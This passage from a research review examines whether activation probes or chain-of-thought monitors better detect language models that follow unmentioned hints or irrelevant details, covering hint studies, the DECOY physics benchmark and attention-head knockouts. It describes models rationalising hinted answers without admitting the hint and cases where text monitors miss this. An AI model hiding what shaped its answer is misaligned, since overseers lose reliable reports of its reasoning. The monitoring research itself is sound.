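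This result doesn't help a monitor much, since a monitor usually has only one response to read. If a model mentions the hint in 13 per cent of its responses, it has an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but any one response will probably leave it out.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. An unmentioned hint therefore doesn't prove that the model had chosen its answer before it started writing.

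### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether activations reveal the influence of unmentioned hints. They used Qwen-3-8B in its thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, with questions from four benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. There were three kinds of hint:

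- **Sycophancy.** The prompt says that an expert indicates the answer is A.
- **Consistency.** The prompt contains an earlier reply in the model's name that gives A as the answer, and the user then asks the model to explain its reasoning.
- **Metadata.** An XML tag in the prompt marks A as the correct choice.

The researchers made a hinted prompt for every option of every question, so some hints pointed to the right answer. They then compared the model's answers with and without the hint. In an invented example, the question is "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" and the options are (A) lead, (B) mercury, (C) tin and (D) zinc. The model answers B without a hint.

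| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | Motivated |
| C | B | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

A model occasionally switches to an option that is neither its original answer nor the hinted one, and that response gets none of these labels.

Anyone who knows the hint can identify a resistant response from the final answer. Telling motivated responses from aligned ones is harder because the model gives the hinted answer in both cases.

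Mirtaheri and Belkin describe motivated reasoning as rationalising a predetermined answer, much as Claude did when it worked backwards from a suggested cosine. Their label is broader, because it shows only that the answer changed to the hinted option. To focus on unmentioned hints, they excluded chains of thought containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but they did not apply this filter to consistency hints, which produced the largest share of motivated responses. Some of those responses may refer openly to the earlier answer, and a model that defends it may simply be doing what the user asked.

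### The Recursive Feature Machine

A linear probe adds up weighted activations, which isn't enough if the label depends on how two features combine. Suppose one direction represents the hinted option and another represents the option the model would otherwise choose, each with a value of +1 or −1. The options match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the matches from the mismatches.

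Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), it is especially useful when only a few directions matter but the label isn't a simple weighted sum of them. It works as follows:

1. **Measure similarity.** The similarity of two activation vectors x and x′ is

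   K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L)

The matrix M determines how much each direction counts, and L determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so all directions count equally at first.

2. **Fit a predictor.** The prediction for a new vector x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training vectors:

   f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

The method chooses the weights αᵢ so that f is close to 1 for motivated training cases and close to 0 for the others, with a penalty that limits overfitting.

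3. **Find the directions that matter.** The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) shows which small changes to xᵢ would affect the prediction most. The new M is the average of these gradients multiplied by their own transposes:

   M = (1/N) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

4. **Repeat.** With the new M, the method measures similarity again and fits a new predictor. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds.

For example, with L = 10, the vectors (0, 0) and (3, 4) start at a distance of 5 and a similarity of e^−0.5, or about 0.61. If the gradient is (1, 0) at every training point, only the first number affects the prediction. The new M then gives the second number zero weight, so the distance falls to 3 and the similarity rises to about 0.74. The vectors (0, 0) and (0, 4), which were 4 apart, now count as identical.

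The paper's appendix compares RFM probes with linear probes. The RFM probes usually did better, most clearly before the chain of thought, but linear probes did better for Llama after the chain of thought.

### Recovering the hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin first trained probes to identify which option the prompt had hinted at. At the end of the chain of thought, these probes were more than 86 per cent accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. They were less accurate for Llama, but still well above chance.

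Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked accuracy through the chain for Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell nearly to chance (0.25 for four options) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

That may be right, but the hint may still have been available to the model during the dip, because the probe uses the vector at only one token and attention heads can bring in information from the prompt later. The rise at the end could partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which is often the hinted option. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe's accuracy was also high when the final answer didn't follow the hint.

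So the activations represent the hint, but a model can represent a hint and still resist it.

### Before and after the chain of thought

The researchers trained probes on the motivated, resistant and aligned labels to predict whether a hint would change the answer. Before the model wrote anything, the probes could distinguish responses that would be motivated from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, dataset and hint. A developer could use this to stop a suspicious response before the model generates a long chain of thought.

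They then compared the probes with a chain-of-thought monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. The monitor received the hinted prompt, the reasoning, the final answer and a description of the hint. It had to judge whether the model being monitored would probably have answered differently without the hint, and give a score from 0 to 1. The comparison used only motivated and aligned responses.

Probes applied before the chain of thought did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. Probes applied at the end did clearly better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. In one example, Qwen changed its answer to a science question from A to B after a metadata hint and gave reasons for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954 for being motivated by the hint.

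Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that monitoring internal representations is more reliable than monitoring the chain of thought. Their comparison is too uneven to show this in general, because it shows only that trained probes beat one particular untrained monitor. That monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model and received no labelled examples. The probes had a separate training set for each combination of model, dataset and hint type. For three of the datasets, these sets were built from 3,200 questions, with a hinted prompt for every option. The probes could therefore learn how often a given model follows a given hint, and on what sort of question.

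The researchers also didn't report a baseline for the result before the chain of thought, using a text classifier trained on the same prompts. A later experiment on physics problems shows that such a baseline can change the conclusion.

### Does the probe detect the hint's influence?

The design also makes a wrong answer a strong clue that the response is motivated. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of four-option questions right without a hint. It keeps its answer whenever the hint agrees with it, and is equally likely to follow any other hint. Then 80 per cent of aligned answers are right. A motivated answer is right only if the model would otherwise have been wrong, which happens on 20 per cent of questions, and the hint points to the right one of the three remaining options. So about 7 per cent of motivated answers are right.

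A monitor that used only whether the answer was right would then have an AUROC of about 0.87. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' probes could partly predict from activations whether an answer was right, so a probe trained on these labels could use the same information. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report how well correctness alone would predict the labels.

Correctness has this effect in other experiments too. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.70. That was at least as good as any of the purpose-built metrics they tested, though a prompted language model did better. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 correctly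 classified all 22 cases in a test with misleading hints from an authority. But it had been given the correct answers, and a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

The probe could also detect a conflict between the final answer and the model's own preference. When a model gives the hinted answer, the label depends only on whether it would have chosen something else without the hint. The probe could therefore predict the label from activations that still favour another option, even if they contained nothing about the hint's influence. Such a probe could be useful for flagging the conflict, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

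One way to remove the correctness clue is to use only hints towards the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong and kept the responses that became right after a hint without mentioning it. They compared these with problems that the model had solved unaided. Every answer in both groups was right. On mathematics problems, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
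|---|---|---|
| Probe on the completed reasoning | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.61 | 0.75 |

So the probe detected something other than correctness, and did better than the text classifier. But the two groups contained different problems, and the hinted ones were probably harder. The probe on the question alone shows how much this difference could have helped. The researchers removed the hint before recording the activations, so the probe must have relied only on the model's processing of the question and the written reasoning. A better text classifier might find some of the same information in the text.

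Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested models that answered without a chain of thought. He built evaluation sets in which knowing the correct answers wasn't enough to determine whether a hint had caused the model's answer, and reports that a linear probe could still detect this in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. This is evidence that activations contain information beyond whether an answer is correct, though it doesn't show that they are better than written reasoning for detecting the use of hints.

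### Giving the text monitor the same training

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to use hints, then tested four ways to detect when a hint had changed its answer. The first was Qwen3-14B, given instructions but no training on the task. The second was another language model trained on the labelled text, and the third was a probe trained on the activations at the final answer. The fourth was the simplest baseline, which flagged every answer that matched the hint.

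The AUROCs below are for the version of the model that writes out its reasoning. They are averages over several training checkpoints, and the figures for the original datasets are calculated from the reported changes.

| Monitor | Maths, original dataset | Maths, new dataset | Everyday questions, original dataset | Everyday questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
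| Untrained text monitor | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

All the hints gave the correct answer, so the first row also shows how little checking correctness alone would achieve. The probe and the trained text monitor did about equally well in mathematics, but the probe was clearly better on everyday questions, where training the text monitor hardly helped.

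Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model wrote. In mathematics, the final answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 per cent of responses that relied on a hint and 4 per cent of the others. A text monitor can detect this mismatch even if the response never mentions the hint. On everyday questions, they counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, and found one in 26 per cent of responses that relied on a hint and 7 per cent of the others. It is easier to write a plausible argument for a hinted answer to an everyday question than to invent a calculation that leads to a hinted answer in mathematics.

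This supports part of Mirtaheri and Belkin's conclusion, since most of their questions didn't involve calculation. But the evidence comes from one small model that the researchers trained to follow hints. The probe may also have detected which questions were hard for the model, since the model could be counted as relying on a hint only when it would otherwise have answered wrong.

### One answer is a noisy label

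Mirtaheri and Belkin took one answer to each prompt, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This removes random sampling, but if two options are almost equally probable, any added sentence might change the answer, whether or not it contains a hint. Some motivated labels may therefore reflect a near-tie between options rather than the model following the hint, and a probe could predict them by detecting uncertainty. Adding a sentence that favours no option would show how often answers change without a hint.

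Angdembay and colleagues sampled answers randomly and measured how unstable their labels were. They selected problems that the model got wrong without the hint and right with it. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59 per cent of these problems. It failed twice more in a row on only 25 per cent of them in one test and 29 per cent in another. The hint may have made the right answer more likely, but the model could have solved many of these problems without it.

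*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) labels its training cases by comparing the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint. This uses more information than a single answer. A hint that raises an option's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 may change the top answer, while a hint with a much larger effect, such as a rise from 0.05 to 0.40, may leave it the same.

The limit on response length may add more noise. Mirtaheri and Belkin generally allowed 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model in thinking mode, and they don't report how many of Qwen's responses reached the limit.

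### New hints and unknown causes

Anyone who knows where the hint is can remove it and ask the model again to see whether the hint changed the answer. A probe avoids the second run, but it would be much more useful if it also detected hints that nobody had thought to test. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested each probe on one kind of hint and one dataset, and they report no tests of transfer to other kinds of hint or other datasets.

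In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the probe's score did not fall on new mathematics problems and fell by 0.05 on new everyday questions, but the hint was of the same kind throughout. Angdembay and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they applied probes trained on hints to the reasoning behind wrong answers. People had labelled this reasoning as either an honest mistake or unfaithful. For Llama, probes trained on mathematics problems transferred weakly, with an average AUROC of 0.62 across layers, and those trained on logic questions did not transfer. For Qwen, only the probes trained on logic questions transferred. There may be some common signal, but whether a probe detects it depends on the model and the training data.

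Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, and that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones. They also do not establish which features the probes use or whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

Li and colleagues looked for such a cause in DeepSeek-14B, using questions where a misleading hint from an authority had changed a correct answer. They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

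R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the correct answer's logit minus the hinted answer's. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, R is 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the preference that the hint removed. In an initial scan, patches restored more in the cases where the hint had changed the answer than in matched controls, but this difference did not hold up in stronger tests. None of the seven tests isolated a compact mechanism. The hint's influence may be spread across the model, or these methods may be too limited to find a compact mechanism.

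## Irrelevant details in physics problems

An irrelevant detail can affect a model even if, unlike a hint, it doesn't suggest an answer. In the kinetic-energy problem from Mishra and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the correct answer of 36 J when the laboratory floor was made larger, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats.

The problem comes from DECOY, a benchmark of 155 prompt families, each with four prompts that differ in one detail. Mishra and colleagues used it to test whether a probe could predict from Qwen's activations, before the model answers, that such a detail will shift its confidence. They also compared the probe with simpler signals trained on the same labels, which few probe studies do.

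### Proving that the detail is irrelevant

When adding a sentence to a problem changes a model's answer, the sentence may have changed the problem itself. DECOY rules this out by starting from a formula, such as E = ½mv², before any text is written. A computer algebra program confirms that the added detail is not one of the formula's variables, that the formula gives the stated answer to within one part in a million, and that the values are physically plausible. Language models could reword the problems but not change the physics.

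The researchers tested this procedure on 30 templates. It accepted all 30 when they rewrote the formula in an equivalent form, and rejected all 30 when they added the detail to the formula. They have not yet asked physicists whether the details also seem irrelevant.

There are three types of detail:

- **An irrelevant variable** (35 families). For example, a problem about the force on an object moving in a circle also gives the temperature of the track wall.
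- **A distractor with the right units** (105 families). A problem asks for the torque on one system and also gives the torque on a second, unconnected system. The units don't help the model rule this number out.
- **Equivalent units** (15 families). A meter shows a power of 200 W, 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW, and the problem asks for the power in watts. Here the program proves that the conversion is exact.

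The third type isn't really an irrelevant detail, because the model needs the number. Even a careful solver might also be a little less sure of the version that requires a conversion than of the one that prints the answer.

### Measuring the drop

One torque problem shows how the sensitivity score works. A force of 20 N acts on a lever 0.4 m long at an angle of 60 degrees, so the torque is 0.4 × 20 × sin 60° ≈ 6.928 N·m. The irrelevant detail is the torque on the other system:

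| Other torque (N·m) | Qwen's answer (N·m) | Log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (base version) | 13.86 | −45.53 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.56 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.00 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.47 |

The three drops from the base version are 10.03, −0.53 and 0.94 nats. The score S is the largest drop, 10.03 nats, which is far above the threshold of 0.5 nats. A drop of 0.5 nats divides the probability of the correct answer by 1.65. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold after a pilot with 30 families.

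By this standard, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9 per cent). The other 15 families were reserved for a later test. Both models were sensitive on only 25 families, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the problem. Qwen was sensitive on 34 per cent of families with irrelevant variables, 53 per cent of those with distractors in the right units, and all five with equivalent units.

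Mishra and colleagues say that an ideal solver would score zero because it would do the same calculation on all four prompts. That is true if the solver's probabilities depend only on the physics, but a language model's probabilities also depend on how the answer is written. A log-probability of −45 is a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, so the drop of ten nats in the torque problem is between two probabilities that are both practically zero. Format may be part of the reason, since the researchers scored the text "6.928 N*m", while Qwen writes replies such as "Answer: 6.84 N.m". That reply is within 1.3 per cent of the right answer and is the closest of the four, although Qwen gave it in the version with the lowest score.

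The score also doesn't account for ordinary variation. If the four log-probabilities varied purely at random, at least one altered version would fall below the base in three families out of four. Most of these drops might be under 0.5 nats, but checking this requires measuring how much the score changes after a harmless edit, such as renaming the object.

### Numbers that nearly match

Among distractors in the right units, the ones with the largest effects were close to the answer. One was the torque of 6.9, where the answer was 6.928. Another was a frequency of 1.6 Hz, where the answer was 1.592 Hz, which caused a drop of 5.56 nats. But across 100 families, closeness and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.07. Apart from a few near matches with very large effects, there was little trend.

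One possible cause is that the model copies numbers from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. A model that has just read "6.9" may therefore favour 6.9 over 6.928. Copying doesn't easily explain every case, though. In one family the correct force is 18 N, so copying should have made that answer more likely when the wall temperature was 18 °C, but its log-probability fell by 2.30 nats.

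Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before 100 estimation questions with nine options each. The sentence contained either a number or, as a control, a string of X's of the same length. A high number moved the average estimate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 20 per cent of the range of options, but that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2 per cent. Qwen was also the more susceptible model in DECOY. DECOY has no control like the string of X's, which separates the effect of a number from the effect of an extra sentence.

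Distractions also change the answers of larger models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 benchmarks. Its average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added an unrelated document, and to 48.0 when they added misleading material written for the question. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points on mathematics problems with distractors. The most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to some other person or thing in the problem, much like the second system's torque.

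### The probe and its rivals

Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which families were sensitive. It reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, so it can run before the model writes anything. They tested it on 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, holding out one at a time. These are the AUROCs for the probe and some of its rivals:

| Signal | AUROC | What it requires |
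|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.766 | Activations |
| Sensitivity probe | 0.760 | Activations |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | Output probabilities |
| Nine measurements combined, without activations | 0.705 | Output probabilities and the prompt |
| Comparison of answers to two versions | 0.668 | Two answers |
| Classifier on the prompt's words | 0.651 | The prompt |
| Classifier on the chain of thought | 0.599 | Written reasoning |
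| Language model as judge, without training | 0.480 | A second model |

The probe was clearly better than the signals that use only text, with a gain of 0.11 over the prompt's words. Many studies would have reported only this comparison, but the two alternatives at the top of the table make the result much less impressive.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p

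where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33 nats, and if both have 0.5, it is 0.69. "Fitted" means that a small classifier learned from the labelled families how to turn the entropy into a prediction of sensitivity. This makes the comparison fairer than one between a trained probe and an untrained monitor, as in Mirtaheri and Belkin's work on hints. Like the probe, fitted entropy needs only one run of the model on the prompt.

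An undecided model should be more sensitive, because the same change in logits lowers its log-probability for the correct answer more. Suppose the correct answer competes with one wrong answer, and a distractor lowers the correct answer's logit by 1. If the correct answer's probability was 0.99, it falls to 0.973, a drop of 0.02 nats in log-probability. If it was 0.5, it falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.62 nats, and the family counts as sensitive. The label therefore partly measures how sure the model already was of the correct answer.

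This may also explain why the correctness probe succeeded, since it learned to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly rather than whether it was sensitive. Even before a model answers, such probes can work well. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded just after models read trivia questions. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted whether the model would correctly answer other sets of factual questions.

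Mishra and colleagues removed the part of their sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, and the AUROC fell only to 0.738. They conclude that the sensitivity probe detects something beyond correctness. The result is some evidence for this, but a correctness probe measures difficulty imperfectly, so the remaining score could still partly reflect difficulty.

The 0.760 also depends on averaging the activations from all four versions of a problem. A monitor in use would normally see only one version, and anyone who could write all four would already know which detail to suspect and could delete it. A separate probe that read a single version scored 0.747, so the averaging made little difference.

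### Why a lead of 0.033 settles nothing

The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of fitted entropy. To see whether this could be luck, the researchers used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 135 families at random from the 135 in the panel, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the AUROC of both signals on this same set of families, and subtract one from the other.
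3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

The pairing matters because some sets of families are easier for both signals. If the probe scores 0.80 on one set and 0.72 on another, while entropy scores 0.77 and 0.69, each score changes by 0.08 but the difference between them is 0.03 on both sets. Comparing the signals' separate intervals would hide this consistent difference.

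The interval for the difference between the probe and entropy ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data are compatible with the probe being somewhat worse than entropy, equally good or much better. Mishra and colleagues say that the probe performs on par with entropy, which is slightly too strong, since a gain of 0.141 would be well worth having. The intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of families, so it would take about 1,400 families to distinguish a difference of 0.033 from zero.

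Even this comparison probably favours the probe, because layer 18 was chosen as the best of 28 and the interval doesn't account for that choice. In a separate run testing sensitivity to the threshold, the probe scored 0.731 at the usual 0.5 nats, almost the same as entropy's 0.727.

A monitor could also use both kinds of signal. Adding activations to the nine other measurements raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.137) just includes zero. The nine measurements together also did worse than fitted entropy alone, even though they included entropy, so they were not the best baseline to add activations to.

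Studies with more data have found small but real gains, although they predict wrong answers rather than sensitivity. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used the same Qwen and Llama models, with more than 8,600 answers per model on one task and about 1,750 on another. Its baseline combined the prompt, the answer, the answer's token probabilities and its agreement with other sampled answers. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 when the models had to recall identifiers from security catalogues, where the baseline already scored 0.97 or higher. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline could use the whole response.

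In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline by 0.05. Their correctness probe scored 0.81 on two reasoning models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used features of the written text. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the required 0.05.

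Probes look better against weaker baselines. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe beat the combination of entropy and length by more than 0.21 early in the reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes predicted a question's difficulty better than the question's words or length did. Neither comparison shows how much a probe would add to all the signals that take less compute, combined.

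### From scores to alarms

Someone who uses a monitor has to choose a threshold. At a threshold where 10 per cent of stable families set off a false alarm, the probe missed 71.4 per cent of sensitive families and fitted entropy missed 64.3 per cent. Applied to 1,000 problems, these rates give the following results if half of the problems are sensitive, as in DECOY, or if only 5 per cent are:

| Sensitive problems | Monitor | Correct alarms | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
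|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Probe | 143 | 357 | 50 | 74% |
| 500 | Entropy | 179 | 321 | 50 | 78% |
| 50 | Probe | 14 | 36 | 95 | 13% |
| 50 | Entropy | 18 | 32 | 95 | 16% |

When sensitive problems are rare, about seven of every eight alarms from the probe are false, and the probe still misses most of the sensitive problems. An alarm would therefore be a poor reason to reject an answer, but these error rates could be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a check that takes little compute, such as asking the model again without the suspicious sentence.

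At this threshold, entropy caught 25 of the 70 sensitive families and the probe caught 20. Entropy can do better here despite its lower AUROC because AUROC averages over all thresholds. But entropy's lead is only five families, so it is no more certain than the probe's lead in AUROC.

Mishra and colleagues point out that the probe had the best Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The probe scored 0.204 and entropy scored 0.214, while always predicting 50 per cent would score 0.25. Entropy was slightly better on another measure, which compares predicted probabilities with how often families were actually sensitive. These results give no strong reason to prefer either monitor, but entropy has the advantage of not requiring access to activations.

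### Knocking out four attention heads

The probe shows only that some activations go with sensitivity. To look for a cause, the researchers took 20 families in which a distractor with the right units had a strong effect, and knocked out four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen. They measured the recovery:

R = (S − S′) / S

where S is the sensitivity before the knockout and S′ the sensitivity after it. R is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the drop disappears.

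| Change in Qwen | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Knock out heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Knock out head 11 alone | 1.848 |
| Make random changes of the same size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Make the same kind of knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Patch in activations from a stable family with a distractor | 0.590 |
| Patch in activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Patch in activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

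Head 11 accounts for almost all of the effect. Random changes did almost nothing, so the result isn't due to disturbing the model in general. The knockout also didn't reduce Qwen's physics accuracy on 40 other families, which went from 70.0 to 71.3 per cent.

However, a recovery of 1.870 means that knocking out head 11 reversed the drop instead of just removing it. If S was 2 nats, S′ is −1.74. Because S is the largest of the three drops, a negative value means that all three altered versions now make the correct answer more probable than the base version does. The detail still affects Qwen's confidence almost as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. The score counts such a family as stable because it only measures drops. Mishra and colleagues also report an average of 0.969 after capping each family's recovery at 1, but the cap counts every overshoot as a perfect repair. So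 head 11 strongly influences the distractor's effect, but knocking it out doesn't eliminate that effect.

The last control in the table is also puzzling. The researchers count its near-zero value as a pass because unrelated activations shouldn't help. But if this layer introduces the distractor's influence, replacing its activations with ones from another problem might be expected to remove that influence, unless the other problem introduces a similar one.

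The same four heads also affected five families with irrelevant variables, but four of the five families with equivalent units recovered by less than 0.35. In a reverse test, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations of 30 stable families. Even at twice the normal strength, this made only 37 per cent of them sensitive. The probe's direction therefore accounts for only part of the behaviour.

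The method had no reliable effect in the other two models. In Llama, the average recovery was 1.748, but the interval was −3.5 to 6.7. Recovery is unstable when S is small, because a change of 1 nat gives a recovery of 2 if S is 0.5 and 0.1 if S is 10. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained to reason, the recovery was 0.086.

Other researchers have had more success with Llama, using a different intervention. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, chose about ten heads in each of four models, including base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They stopped these heads from reading the irrelevant text but otherwise left them working. Averaged over four tasks that they had not used to choose the heads, this restored 57 per cent of the accuracy the models had lost to distractors. It also kept most of the benefit of helpful text. When they blocked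 20 heads, including some that also read useful context, they recovered only about 30 per cent.

Kukreja and colleagues also found a recovery above 100 per cent in one test, where they replaced the whole vector at the last token with one from a run without the distractor. The model got more problems right with this replacement than it had without any distractor, which is an improvement, whereas an overshoot in DECOY is only a different kind of sensitivity.

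Looking for the responsible heads one at a time may also be too simple. Owusu and colleagues compared methods that select whole components with methods that select connections between them. With high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best connection method scored 0.97 out of 1 at reproducing the anchor's effect, compared with 0.63 for the best component method.

### New problems and new domains

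After training the probe, Mishra and colleagues froze a version that read layer 16 and tested it on the 15 remaining families. Its AUROC was 0.820, higher than on the original panel. But eight of the ten families with equivalent units were sensitive, compared with two of the five with distractors. Scoring every family with equivalent units high and every other family low would therefore give an AUROC of 0.70. The probe's AUROC was 0.69 among the families with equivalent units and 0.67 among those with distractors, where it ranked four of six pairs correctly.

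The results for new domains are no clearer. When the researchers held out a whole domain of physics, such as thermodynamics, the AUROC was 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels should normally give about 0.5, so either the shuffling left much of the original pattern in place or the score reflects something other than sensitivity. In either case, the 0.750 is not evidence of transfer to new domains.

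The main result may have a similar weakness. In 71 per cent of cases, a held-out family came from the same template cluster as a family in the training data. The probe's mistakes suggest that it relied on this overlap. It gave a score of 0.998 to a stable momentum problem that was worded like sensitive problems but whose distractor was not close to the answer. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe detects template type well and numerical closeness poorly, although closeness produced the largest effects.

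The probe also does not generalize across types of irrelevant detail. A probe trained on irrelevant variables scored 0.45 on distractors with the right units, and one trained on those distractors scored 0.51 on irrelevant variables. For Llama, the best layer was the one before any processing, where the vectors contain only the tokens themselves, so the researchers do not claim that a probe works for that model.

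### Shortcut reasoning or its trace?

In the kinetic-energy problem, Qwen answers 36 J for every floor area, and no simple rule would get 36 J from the area. The area therefore doesn't lead Qwen to its answer, and the change in confidence isn't shortcut reasoning. It is at most a trace, a sign that an irrelevant number had some effect while the model found the right answer in another way. But if a developer samples answers at random and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.9 to 0.32, most of the answers will be wrong.

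An answer that follows the irrelevant detail would be better evidence of a shortcut, as Claude's cosine followed the number the user suggested. Qwen's answers to the torque problem don't show this. It answered 6.84 when the other torque was 6.9, which could be partial copying, but it answered 8.0 both when the other torque was 10.0 and when it was 14.0.

Llama's answers to the same problem look more like a shortcut. It answered 8 N·m in all four versions, which is the force times the length of the lever, ignoring the angle. That rule works whenever the force acts at a right angle, but it fails here. DECOY labels the family as sensitive for Llama, but only because the log-probability of 6.928, an answer Llama never gave, fell by 2 nats when the other torque was 6.9. If Llama had ignored the other torque, it could have made the same mistake four times and the family would have counted as stable.

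## Metaphors that steer reasoning

A metaphor can suggest an answer without stating it, much like a hint, but it is part of the problem's description. A detail such as the temperature of a wall, by contrast, gives a model no reason to prefer one answer to a physics problem over another.

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people use metaphors to think as well as to speak, understanding one domain, often an abstract one, in terms of another they know better. For example, someone who says a theory has weak foundations is treating theories as buildings. This kind of mapping between domains is called a conceptual metaphor.

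A conceptual metaphor can act as a shortcut because it carries conclusions from one domain into another. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) quotes an example from the economist Paul Krugman, who objected to the idea that a proposed stimulus bill would "jump-start" the American economy. A stalled car may run by itself after a jump-start, but whether an economy will depends on why it is weak, and Krugman thought the causes were long-term. The metaphor therefore made short-term measures look sufficient.

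A metaphor can also be a useful heuristic. An epidemiologist in Chicago ran a crime-prevention programme modelled on programmes against AIDS and tuberculosis, and crime may well spread from person to person, as those diseases do. Reasoning by metaphor is a shortcut only when it replaces examining the facts that decide the question.

### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the suggestions into enforcement (such as more police or longer sentences) and social reform (such as better schools or less poverty).

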